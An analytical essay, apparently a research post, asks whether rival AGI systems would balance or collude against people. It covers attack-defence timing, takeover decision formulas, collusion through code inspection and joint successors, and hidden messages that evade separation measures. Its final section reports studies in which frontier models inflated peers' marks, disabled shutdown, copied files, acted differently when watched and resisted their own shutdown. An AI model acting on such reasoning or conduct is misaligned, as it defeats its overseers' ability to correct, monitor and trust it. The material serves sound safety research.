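The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first system may also win in the last two rows. If an attack takes ten days, the lag is seven days and defence takes five days, then the attack comes two days before the defence is ready.

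The figure of 0.92 illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast, since nearly all of it comes from the guess that attacks take days and lags last months. For the balancing argument, the formula implies more generally that equality alone would protect neither system if attack is quicker than defence. Even when the two are exactly level, so that *LT* is zero, the one that moves first wins.

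### What the model assumes

The simple version rests on eight assumptions:

1. The first system can only attack or pursue other goals, and the second can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack always succeeds against a system without a completed defence, and always fails against a system with one.
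6. The contest has one round.
7. Neither system knows what the other has decided to do.
8. The systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Takeoff time cancels out only if both systems also develop equally fast. If a developer spends an extra month making its system safe, that month has the same effect as an extra month of lag. A more serious problem is that the speed of the final stretch matters in Bostrom's example, where a strongly superintelligent system faces a much weaker one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this makes no difference in their model, where relative capability does not affect whether an attack succeeds. They accept that it would matter if a more capable attacker had a better chance. That seems likely, and a more capable system would probably also need less time to attack.

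Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four assumptions in later versions of the model. Once a system can choose, it compares the value of victory (*V*), of a failed attack (*F*) and of not attacking (*N*). If *p* is its estimate of the chance of victory, it attacks when

p · V + (1 − p) · F > N,

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than (N − F) / (V − F). Suppose victory is worth 100 to the system and leaving its rival alone is worth 40. If a failed attack is worth 20, the system attacks at any chance above 25 per cent. If failure brings retaliation that lowers its value to −140, the system needs a chance above 75 per cent. The balancing argument therefore depends heavily on what rivals can do to an attacker that fails. With little to fear from failure, a system would gamble on poor odds.

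The follower might attack too, but it starts later. Its attack succeeds only if *AT* + *LT* is less than *DT*, and the leader may strike first. Systems that do not know which of them is ahead should therefore be more cautious, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AGI systems less information about their rivals' capabilities. They recognise that political scientists usually expect good information to prevent wars, but it does so by helping the parties reach a bargain, and their model rules out bargaining.

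### Several followers, and defences prepared in advance

A leader with several rivals has to beat all of them, and attacking them all at once divides its resources. If it has a 92 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.92⁵, or about 66 per cent. In the example with severe retaliation, that would no longer be enough to make an attack worthwhile. But the outcomes are independent only if the rivals have different weaknesses. If all five rely on the same operating system, one flaw could expose them all.

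Followers could do better by joining forces. They could share repairs to their software, which would shorten the defence time, or share research, which would shorten the lag. They could also agree to cut off trade with any system that attacked. Kokotajlo doubts that they would share research easily. He thinks AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, so rivals would find it harder to pool research than to trade or join an embargo. He adds that a successful coalition is in effect another single project, which might itself gain a decisive strategic advantage.

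A defence prepared in advance changes the result more reliably. People can find and repair flaws in a system's software before the system can defend itself, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count this as a reduction in defence time (*DT*). But in their first numerical case, even a *DT* of zero would not help, because the attack comes after six days and the follower needs 60 to catch up. People or earlier AI systems would need to have the defence in place at least 54 days before the follower's takeoff ended.

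Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting the resources of AGI systems. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the defence is ready after 101 days, one day too late. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50 per cent longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126.

### Is attack quicker than defence?

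Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take most of their evidence from computer security, where many researchers think attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side can find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed.

The political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that this advantage can reverse as both sides invest more. A simplified version of their idea shows how. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *q*. The defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to hold

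100 · q · (1 − q)

usable flaws. If *q* is 1 per cent, the expected number is about 1. At 50 per cent it rises to 25, at 99 per cent it is back to about 1, and at 99.9 per cent it is 0.1. More investment by both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender, who wins when almost nothing is left to find.

AI systems that search software for flaws could push *q* up quickly for both sides. The results so far are good for defenders as well as attackers. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. GLM-5.3, however, built cheap attacks from Firefox repairs before those repairs had reached users.

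The Firefox result points to a weakness in the simple calculation. After finding a flaw, defenders have to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every machine, while an attacker can study the repair as soon as it is public. Programmers also keep adding software with new flaws. Better AI could shorten the search for flaws much more than it shortens installation, and so make attack faster relative to defence for some years, even if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about the eventual outcome. Neither result measures how long an AGI would need to disable a well-prepared rival, which the model needs as an input.

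### Nuclear retaliation

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But some states already have nuclear weapons, which give them a defence that does not depend on software, and a leader may have to overcome those states.

Patell and Guest note that the leader would have a decisive advantage only if it could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, and they consider it far from clear that this is possible. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say they think a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons is the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. They also point out that no one can rehearse a first strike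 against the real target, so the attacker could hardly be confident that it would work. Even a strike that was 95 per cent effective would be an enormous gamble, because it would leave a country that had 1,500 warheads ready to use with 75.

Nuclear deterrence is a strong objection to the idea that a lead of a few months would let one country dominate another. The objection is weaker if the leader is a misaligned system acting for itself. Such a system might care about its data centres but not about cities, and it could arrange for someone else to be blamed. Nuclear weapons also protect only their owners, so a company without a government behind it cannot rely on them.

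### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a lead of this kind from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This four-year lag was long, even though Soviet spies had been inside the American project. The United States did not use its lead to dominate the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted in any international control body, rejected the plan.

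Bostrom's followers often treat this as a case of restraint. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, attributes the restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" and warns that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. A participant in Grace's discussion argued that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and of being destroyed, but that an AI system with vast ambitions might accept it.

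However, the United States probably could not have dominated the world even if it had tried. In mid-1946 it had about nine bombs, and it would have had to fly them through Soviet air defences. Another participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The loss of several cities might only have provoked it to overrun western Europe. The monopoly also did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The episode suggests that a large lead in one weapon may not be a decisive advantage until its owner has produced that weapon in quantity. It is weak evidence that the holder of a decisive advantage would refrain from using it, because the United States may not have had one.

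Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group within it could easily have done so. A president needed scientists, aircrews and the consent of Congress. An AI system that can run many copies of itself would depend on fewer people.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests are the usual example of a small force defeating a large empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca. In Grace's discussion, one participant argued that two such conquests could hardly be a fluke.

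Historians such as Matthew Restall and Ross Hassig give Spanish technology less credit for the conquests. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. By then smallpox, to which the local people had no immunity, had killed much of the city's population, including its new ruler. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined him. Both commanders also received reinforcements.

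These facts weaken the claim that steel, horses and guns were enough to conquer an empire. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could find local allies too. Its bid for power might look like a war between human factions in which the system advises one side and ends up in charge.

His reply exposes a problem for the balancing argument. The Tlaxcalans did what a balance of power requires by joining with others against the strongest state they knew, but they misjudged who would be the greater danger once that state had fallen. Rival AI systems, or their owners, could make the same mistake if a newcomer offered to help them against the current leader.

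### Would the defenders have strong AI too?

All these arguments compare an advanced attacker with defenders who have advanced less. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged that comparison in July 2025 in a reply to AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published in April. In its worse ending, American and Chinese AI systems agree to create a superintelligence called Consensus-1. It gains control of the economy and the armed forces, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

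Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading system almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that a world with the medicine and industry that AI 2027 describes could also filter the air in its buildings, detect new germs early and repair most flaws in its software. People's own AI systems could warn them of manipulation. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model's terms, much of the defence would be in place before the attack began. One of his conditions for this was that local authorities, human or AI, should run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and that Consensus-1 should not control them all.

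Critics of his reply accept that such defences could defeat a sudden knockout blow but doubt that this would decide the war. France might protect its power grid and networks against a superintelligence and still lose to an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. The Lag-Attack-Defence model cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes that a completed defence stops every later attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a struggle between AGI systems and humanity would be closer to a conventional war, in which production and numbers count.

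The critics also doubt that Buterin's condition about local control would be met. In AI 2027 the American government already trusts the leading company's systems, and using several suppliers for the armed forces would slow the country in its race with China. A real government might still prefer several suppliers, as armed forces often do for other equipment. The defenders would then have AI systems from different developers, but those systems could still side with the attacker.

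## Would evenly matched AI systems oppose one another or collude?

Even if no AI system had a useful lead and each could block any rival's bid for power, they would keep one another in check only if they wanted to. Systems with different goals compete for computers, energy and influence, which gives each a reason to stop the others. But people hold resources that all the systems could use, and people can switch any of them off, so the systems might gain more by joining forces against people than by holding one another back.

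### The case for collusion

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and in points 34 and 35 he rejects the argument that several AI systems would keep one another in check. In point 34, he says he thinks people could not take part in agreements among superintelligences, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In a world with twenty superintelligences, he expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

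Point 35 concerns plans to have one AI system check another. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that secretly wants only staples designs microscopic machines, and a system that secretly wants only paperclips inspects the designs. Without knowing what the inspector wants, the designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets its designs through. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design, although people expect it to reject one because it has no use for a universe full of staples. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. The inspector can see, but people cannot, that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the inspector.

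Yudkowsky applies point 35 only to systems clever enough to reason about one another's code, so people might still be able to play weaker systems off against each other. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that AGIs could collude without this ability. Powerful parties that hate one another, such as oligarchs or colonial empires, often exploit a weaker party together. Ruthenis thinks they can do this because they communicate faster and more fully with one another than with the weaker party. This lets them complete more rounds of negotiation, and in each round they can protect their own interests at the expense of anyone absent.

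He illustrates this with a story about two industrial nations that arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. The nations are old enemies and care little about the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation to the resources it wants and the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe next meets its chosen partner. The partner hints at the tribe's hostility to score a point in another dispute, which makes the other nation suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually the other nation understands the scheme and makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations agree to cheat the tribe.

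A commenter on the post objected that colonial powers mostly raced and fought one another, while local peoples took sides. The choice of ally mattered, and the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Colonial history includes both rivalry and cooperation between powers. Rivalry can help weaker groups while it lasts, but they have little say in when it ends. Britain and France fought for North America in the 1750s with Indigenous allies on each side. Those allies lost much of their bargaining power in 1763, when France gave up its territory on the mainland. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

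The computer engineer Wei Dai expects AI systems to cooperate far more easily than people do, for example by merging into one system. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he replies to Hanson, who had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Hanson thought people would be safe if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai answers that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protect people.

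He also concludes that safety might make a system a worse partner. A system that people cannot shut down or change would seem unable to merge with one that they can. If merging brings large advantages, competition would favour the systems that people cannot correct.

### When is a plot worth joining?

A game with invented numbers helps to separate the things that collusion depends on. Two AI systems each decide whether to join a plot against people or to report it, without knowing what the other will do. Reporting pays 20 for certain. A joint plot pays 30 on average, allowing for the chance that people defeat it. A system that plots alone gets 0, because the other one reports it. If a system thinks the other will plot with probability *p*, it should plot only if

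30p > 20,

so it must be more than two-thirds sure of its partner.

Now suppose there are five systems with the same payoffs, and a single report is enough to ruin the plot. If each of the other four will join with probability *q*, and they choose independently, the condition becomes

30q⁴ > 20.

Each system must now be about 90 per cent sure that each of the others will collude, or about 98 per cent sure with Yudkowsky's twenty systems. Adding systems therefore makes people safer, but only if the systems choose independently.

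Similar training makes the systems' decisions correlated. Suppose each system is 80 per cent likely to plot, and that shared training sometimes makes them all decide alike, while the rest of the time they choose independently.

| How often shared training makes them decide alike | Chance that all four others join | Average payoff from plotting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 12 | Report |
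| Half the time | 60% | 18 | Report |
| Three-quarters of the time | 70% | 21 | Plot |
| Always | 80% | 24 | Plot |

The plot becomes worthwhile in the bottom row because the four partners' decisions are more closely linked, which brings the chance that all four join closer to the chance that any one does. The systems themselves are no more inclined to plot than those in the top row. A system may even be able to use its own reasoning as evidence. If it finds the plot attractive and knows that the other four are copies of itself, it can be much more than 80 per cent sure that they will join. Systems from rival developers fall somewhere between strangers and copies.

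Ruthenis describes an extreme form of this argument. He expects superintelligences to converge on the same good methods of reasoning, whereas poor reasoners each make their own mistakes. Each superintelligence could then predict the others' decisions by examining its own, and they could conspire without exchanging a message. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when questioned separately. But two systems can reason equally well and still decide differently if they have different goals or information. Similarity can also protect people, because if a developer has successfully trained a model to report plots, all its copies will report them.

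The payoffs matter as much as trust. If people raise the reward for reporting from 20 to 25, a system must be 83 per cent sure of a single partner, or 96 per cent sure of each of four, before it will plot. If the reward exceeds 30, no amount of trust makes the plot worthwhile. But a system with vast ambitions might value a joint plot at 1,000. If the reward were 20 again, it would plot with one partner it was only 2 per cent sure of, or with four if it was 38 per cent sure of each. Ruthenis likens human rewards here to offering a system two extra paperclips while it negotiates with its peers over a galaxy. A system with modest aims, which a secure supply of computing power would nearly satisfy, would be much easier to win over.

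People also have to know whether a report of a plot is true. Rewarding a system for exposing plots gives it a reason to accuse innocent rivals, and the evidence may lie in a design that only another superintelligence can understand.

### Reading each other's code

Human partners rely on reputation, contracts and courts. Conspirators cannot go to court, but if they are computer programs, inspecting each other's code can give them another basis for cooperation. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one while the other player's program stayed the same. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that this inspection allows credible commitments that are impossible in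 ordinary games.

The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Cooperation represents collusion, and defection represents reporting. Each system gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Unlike in the game with five systems, reporting is the better choice whatever the other system does, as it might be if people gave a bonus for exposing a real plot. Two rational players that can't inspect each other therefore both defect.

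Tennenholtz's simplest solution is a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If a player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. However, any difference between the programs ends cooperation, even one that does not affect what they do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to one copy.

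Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a sturdier program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. According to the theorem, a system of logic that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. If there is a short enough proof of S, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove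 this from DUPOC's code alone, so by the theorem it can also prove S. DUPOC then finds that proof and cooperates.

The same reasoning gives an odd result for CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. CUPOD seems more trusting than DUPOC, but two copies of it defect against each other, because here the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection. Someone guessing from a quick reading which of these programs would collude might well pick the wrong one.

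Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations made up of eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in which the more successful programs spread. When the programs could read each other fully, every population they tried ended in complete cooperation. For programs that know only part of what the other contains, they prove that inspection achieves nothing if each program could be swapped for one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. Both players then defect, as in the ordinary game. In their experiments, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about one another. These are tiny programs in a very simple game, but the result suggests that people could reduce collusion by controlling what AI systems know about each other.

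Neural networks are poorly suited to this kind of proof. The code that runs a network is short and reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers. Nobody knows how to prove from those numbers what a large model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky himself says in *AGI Ruin* that we have no idea what is going on inside these networks. He would answer that superintelligences need only reliable probabilities about one another, not proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) moves in this direction by using language models as approximate interpreters of programs. But a language model can misread a program, so its reading gives a conspirator less assurance than a proof would.

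A system would also have to confirm that its partner is running the network it has shown, with no hidden instructions. Bayesian Investor wonders whether doubts about this would cripple negotiations between AGI systems.

Copies of one model can verify each other more easily. Each can compute a digital fingerprint of its file, and matching fingerprints show that the files are the same, even if neither copy can interpret them. The copies would still have to check that the fingerprints came from the files in use and that neither copy had received secret instructions. Code inspection is therefore most practical between copies of a single model, which are already the weakest check on one another. Better tools for interpreting neural networks could make it practical between different models too. Researchers want such tools so that people can detect dangerous intentions, but AI systems might use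 the same tools to determine which other systems they can trust.

### Building a joint successor

AI systems might avoid having to check each other's code by building a new system together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to a merger between two companies. Merging avoids some of the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts that the companies would face if they traded, but they have to pay managers who may not share the owners' interests. Two AI systems could avoid this conflict of interest by creating a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it. They would have to verify the new system only once, as they built it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than proving what code an existing system is running.

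A joint successor also reduces the need for lasting promises, because once the transfer is complete, neither original system has the power to break the deal. The transfer itself is still risky, but the two systems could hand over their resources a little at a time, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one step.

The paperclip system and the staple system would have to choose the successor's goals carefully. If each system values every extra unit of its product as much as the last, a successor that maximised a weighted average of their goals would usually make only one product, whichever gave the higher weighted value for the same resources. The two systems would have to specify how to divide the resources, or draw lots.

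Systems that cannot merge might rewrite their goals to match one another's. Dai suggests that they could ask a trusted third party to verify the change. He adds that this process might stop when only two blocs remain, since no third party would be left to verify it.

In AI 2027, American and Chinese AI systems agree to create Consensus-1, a joint successor of this kind. The story illustrates how collusion could pass for successful diplomacy. Its authors chose what the systems can do, so it is not evidence that real systems could make or keep such a bargain.

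To carry out a bargain like this, the systems would have to state their goals precisely and then train a network that reliably had those goals. People have not solved this problem, which is why misaligned systems are a danger. Bayesian Investor doubts that an AGI's values would take the form of an explicit formula that two systems could average. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to solve the problem because they would be better researchers than people. Even if he is right, AI systems could for a time be about as capable as human researchers and still unable to build a successor they trust. The systems would also need chips for the training run and a way to hide its purpose from the chips' owners.

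Bayesian Investor thinks AGI systems of roughly human intelligence are unlikely to cooperate this closely. Evolution favoured people who could read other people, whereas developers will probably emphasise that skill less in AI systems. This expectation was reasonable in 2022 but is less so now, because AI systems increasingly interact with one another during training as well as in use.

### Keeping the systems apart

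Drexler, whose work in the 1980s helped start the balancing argument, disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether one AI system can check another. He claims that people can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligences, at least if the systems are "oracles", which answer questions. Bayesian Investor quotes his five measures. Developers should have several different systems propose answers, and different critics examine those answers, so that any one critic can expose a deception. The proposers and critics should have independent or opposing objectives. Each system should be a fixed copy that does not remember earlier problems, and should receive only the information its task requires, usually with no knowledge of the wider situation.

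A commenter on Ruthenis's post describes such a system reviewing the next five minutes of treatment for a patient in intensive care. Milliseconds later, it has lost all memory of the patient and is checking whether a building is structurally sound. It does not know who sent either request or whether anyone is watching, and it has no spare computing time for plotting.

These measures address several of the conditions for a successful plot. Diverse critics restore the independence that makes it so hard for five systems to join a plot. Without memory, systems cannot build trust through a series of small favours. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with its copy in a single move, so removing memory would not stop it, but withholding information would, because it relies on information about the other program.

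Ruthenis argues that if people tried to keep superintelligences separate, the systems could still hide messages in ordinary work, for example in slightly odd phrasing or programming habits that people would not notice. People might reward another AI system for exposing these messages, but he asks how they would ensure that the first one it read did not persuade it to change sides.

Drexler's measures also have drawbacks. Bayesian Investor thinks these are acceptable, but doubts that an ordinary software developer would accept them unless concern about collusion were widespread, and gives the ideas a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. Developers also have commercial reasons not to adopt the measures. A system that works on a project for days needs to remember what it has done, and one that manages a company's computers needs to know a good deal about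 its surroundings. Drexler's claim also does not cover such systems, because they are no longer oracles.

### Would some systems side with people?

Yudkowsky and Ruthenis assume that none of the systems cares about people. Another commenter on Ruthenis's post called this a straw man. He expected some systems to be partly aligned, with some human values, and thought concern for humanity would give them an obvious basis for an alliance. He argued that fully misaligned systems would have no similar basis because their goals are random, though they might form an opposing alliance out of necessity. He compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

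The comparison fits less well than he suggests. The Soviet Union did much of the Allied fighting, and Stalin's government shared little with American democracy except an enemy. States often choose allies based on who threatens them. A partly aligned AI system might likewise join a misaligned one against a more dangerous rival, and people would then depend on a coalition that included a system hostile to them.

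Even so, a few well-disposed systems could make a secret plot much more likely to be exposed. Suppose that each of five independently developed systems has a 30 per cent chance of caring enough about people to report a plot, whatever the reward for joining it. The chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Conspirators could try to exclude the well-disposed systems, but they would have to identify them first, and inviting one by mistake could expose the plot. Once the plot became an open struggle, one honest system would matter much less than each side's resources.

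### Distrust and early attempts

Misaligned systems also pose risks to one another. If they defeated humanity together, they would still have to divide what they gained, and no court could enforce the agreed shares. A pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an example with invented payoffs. If two systems wait and grow stronger together, each gets 50. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and its partner gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. Each system does better by attacking, whatever its partner does, so the alliance fails even though betraying a partner that waits gains only one point.

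The essay argues that rivalry would push AI systems into attacking people too early. A system that waits becomes more capable, but it also gives developers time to release more rivals. Suppose a new system, at first the only one of its kind, has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity. It would then have to beat every comparable system, each with an equal chance of winning. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of systems grows by half, then after three years it has an 8 per cent chance against humanity and is one of about 3.4 systems. Its overall chance is 2.4 per cent, so it does better by waiting. If instead its chance against humanity grows by half every year while the number of systems doubles, its overall chance after three years is only 0.4 per cent, and it would do better to attack at once with a 1 per cent chance.

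On this reasoning, the slowest-improving systems would be under the most pressure to act, and people would see a series of failed attempts long before a competent one. New versions add to the pressure, because a model's replacement, even if only slightly different, may be a rival with different goals.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, provides a formula for the effect of this pressure on a single system. A system earns *r* in each period until people shut it down, which happens with probability *p* per period. It values a reward one period later at γ times its present value. Obedience is then worth

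r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If *r* is 1, γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1 per cent, obedience is worth about 50. A successful takeover removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99, minus any reward used up in the attempt. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, and we assume that an attempt uses up no reward and a failed one yields none, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 51 per cent. If the risk of shutdown or replacement rises to 10 per cent per period, obedience is worth about 9, and a 9 per cent chance of success is enough.

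Saklakov also conjectures that one system with a reason to seize power could draw all the others into conflict. This could happen even among equal systems if attack were faster than defence.

The forum essay assumes that every system has a single goal and must eventually destroy all systems with different goals, an assumption its author does not necessarily accept. Yudkowsky's staple and paperclip systems have equally incompatible goals, but they agree to divide the universe. For a system that values each additional unit equally, half the universe for certain is worth as much as an even chance of the whole, so any damage from a war makes a binding division the better choice. The two arguments differ on whether the systems can make such a division binding, which depends on how reliable code inspection and joint successors are. If those methods become reliable only at a very high level of ability,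 weaker systems would be too suspicious of one another to sustain a conspiracy, but stronger ones might not be.

Early attempts would help people only if they failed without doing great damage and developers responded by changing how they built and used AI systems. A system that expects to be replaced also has less reason to stay in a long conspiracy. If a successful plot would be worth 30 to the system, but it has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving until the plot succeeds, the plot is worth 15 to it now. It should therefore accept a reward of 20 for reporting its partners, even if it trusts them completely.

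## How do current AI systems behave toward other AI systems?

Arguments about collusion usually concern systems far more capable than today's, but researchers can test some of the assumptions on existing models. They can measure whether models from different developers have the same blind spots, whether one model will report honestly on another, and whether models that are supposed to compete actually do.

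### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An AI system is a useful check on another only if it catches mistakes that the other misses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how far models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match 82 per cent of the time. An older measure corrects for this:

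k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

If these two models' results actually match on 91 per cent of questions, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they coincide completely. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to reflect how confident each model is.

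One study compared the mistakes of 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models and found similar results. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even when they shared neither.

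Overlapping mistakes can greatly weaken a check. Suppose one system leaves a dangerous flaw in one program out of ten, and a second system that inspects the programs misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one program in a hundred gets through with a flaw. If their mistakes overlap so much that the inspector misses half of the first system's flaws, one program in twenty gets through with a flaw.

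Models also tend to be lenient toward models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and Meta's model 51 per cent.

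These are correlations, and proving that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which is an unsolved problem. The models also date from before February 2025, and errors in multiple-choice tests may not predict which security flaws or acts of sabotage a model would overlook. A system that overlooks a rival's scheme because they share a blind spot is not colluding, since it has agreed to nothing. But the balancing argument depends on rivals noticing one another's bids for power, and systems bought from several developers may be less independent than one would expect from the number of developers.

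### Will one model report another's failings?

A system that notices a problem must also be willing to report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked at a fictional AI company as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with software tools. It had to assess another AI system or manage the server that held the other system's files. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other system down. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. It was told only how well the two had worked together, for example through a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

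All eight models sometimes protected the other system by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its files to another server, or behaving properly only when they expected people to be watching. The rates reached 99 per cent in some conditions. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered seven of the models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, which still obstructs the people in charge but lets them know about it. It refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other system deserved an appeal.

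The highest rates of protection come from particular models in particular scenarios, with a colleague the model had reason to trust. Models also protected uncooperative colleagues, but less often. These lower rates are more relevant to the balancing argument, because a rival that has competed hard for years is more like an uncooperative colleague than a trusted one.

Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another system was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of another system and in 1 per cent when it did not. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, reports a similar increase in a separate experiment with four models: from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the four models overrode the instruction to shut down, some refused on moral grounds, and some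 complied fully.

Critics doubt that these scenarios reveal much about ordinary use. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that the models may have recognised the situation as artificial and played a role. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised by the results, because the models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. Another researcher, Peter Wallich, thought it sounder to conclude that "models are just doing weird things" and to study them further.

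The researchers partly met the first objection by repeating the file-copying scenarios in two software tools that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the files there too, although the situation was still invented. The researchers also left out any language that stressed the importance of completing the task. This matters because Google DeepMind had found in March 2026 that models almost stopped sabotaging their own shutdown once such language was removed from earlier experiments.

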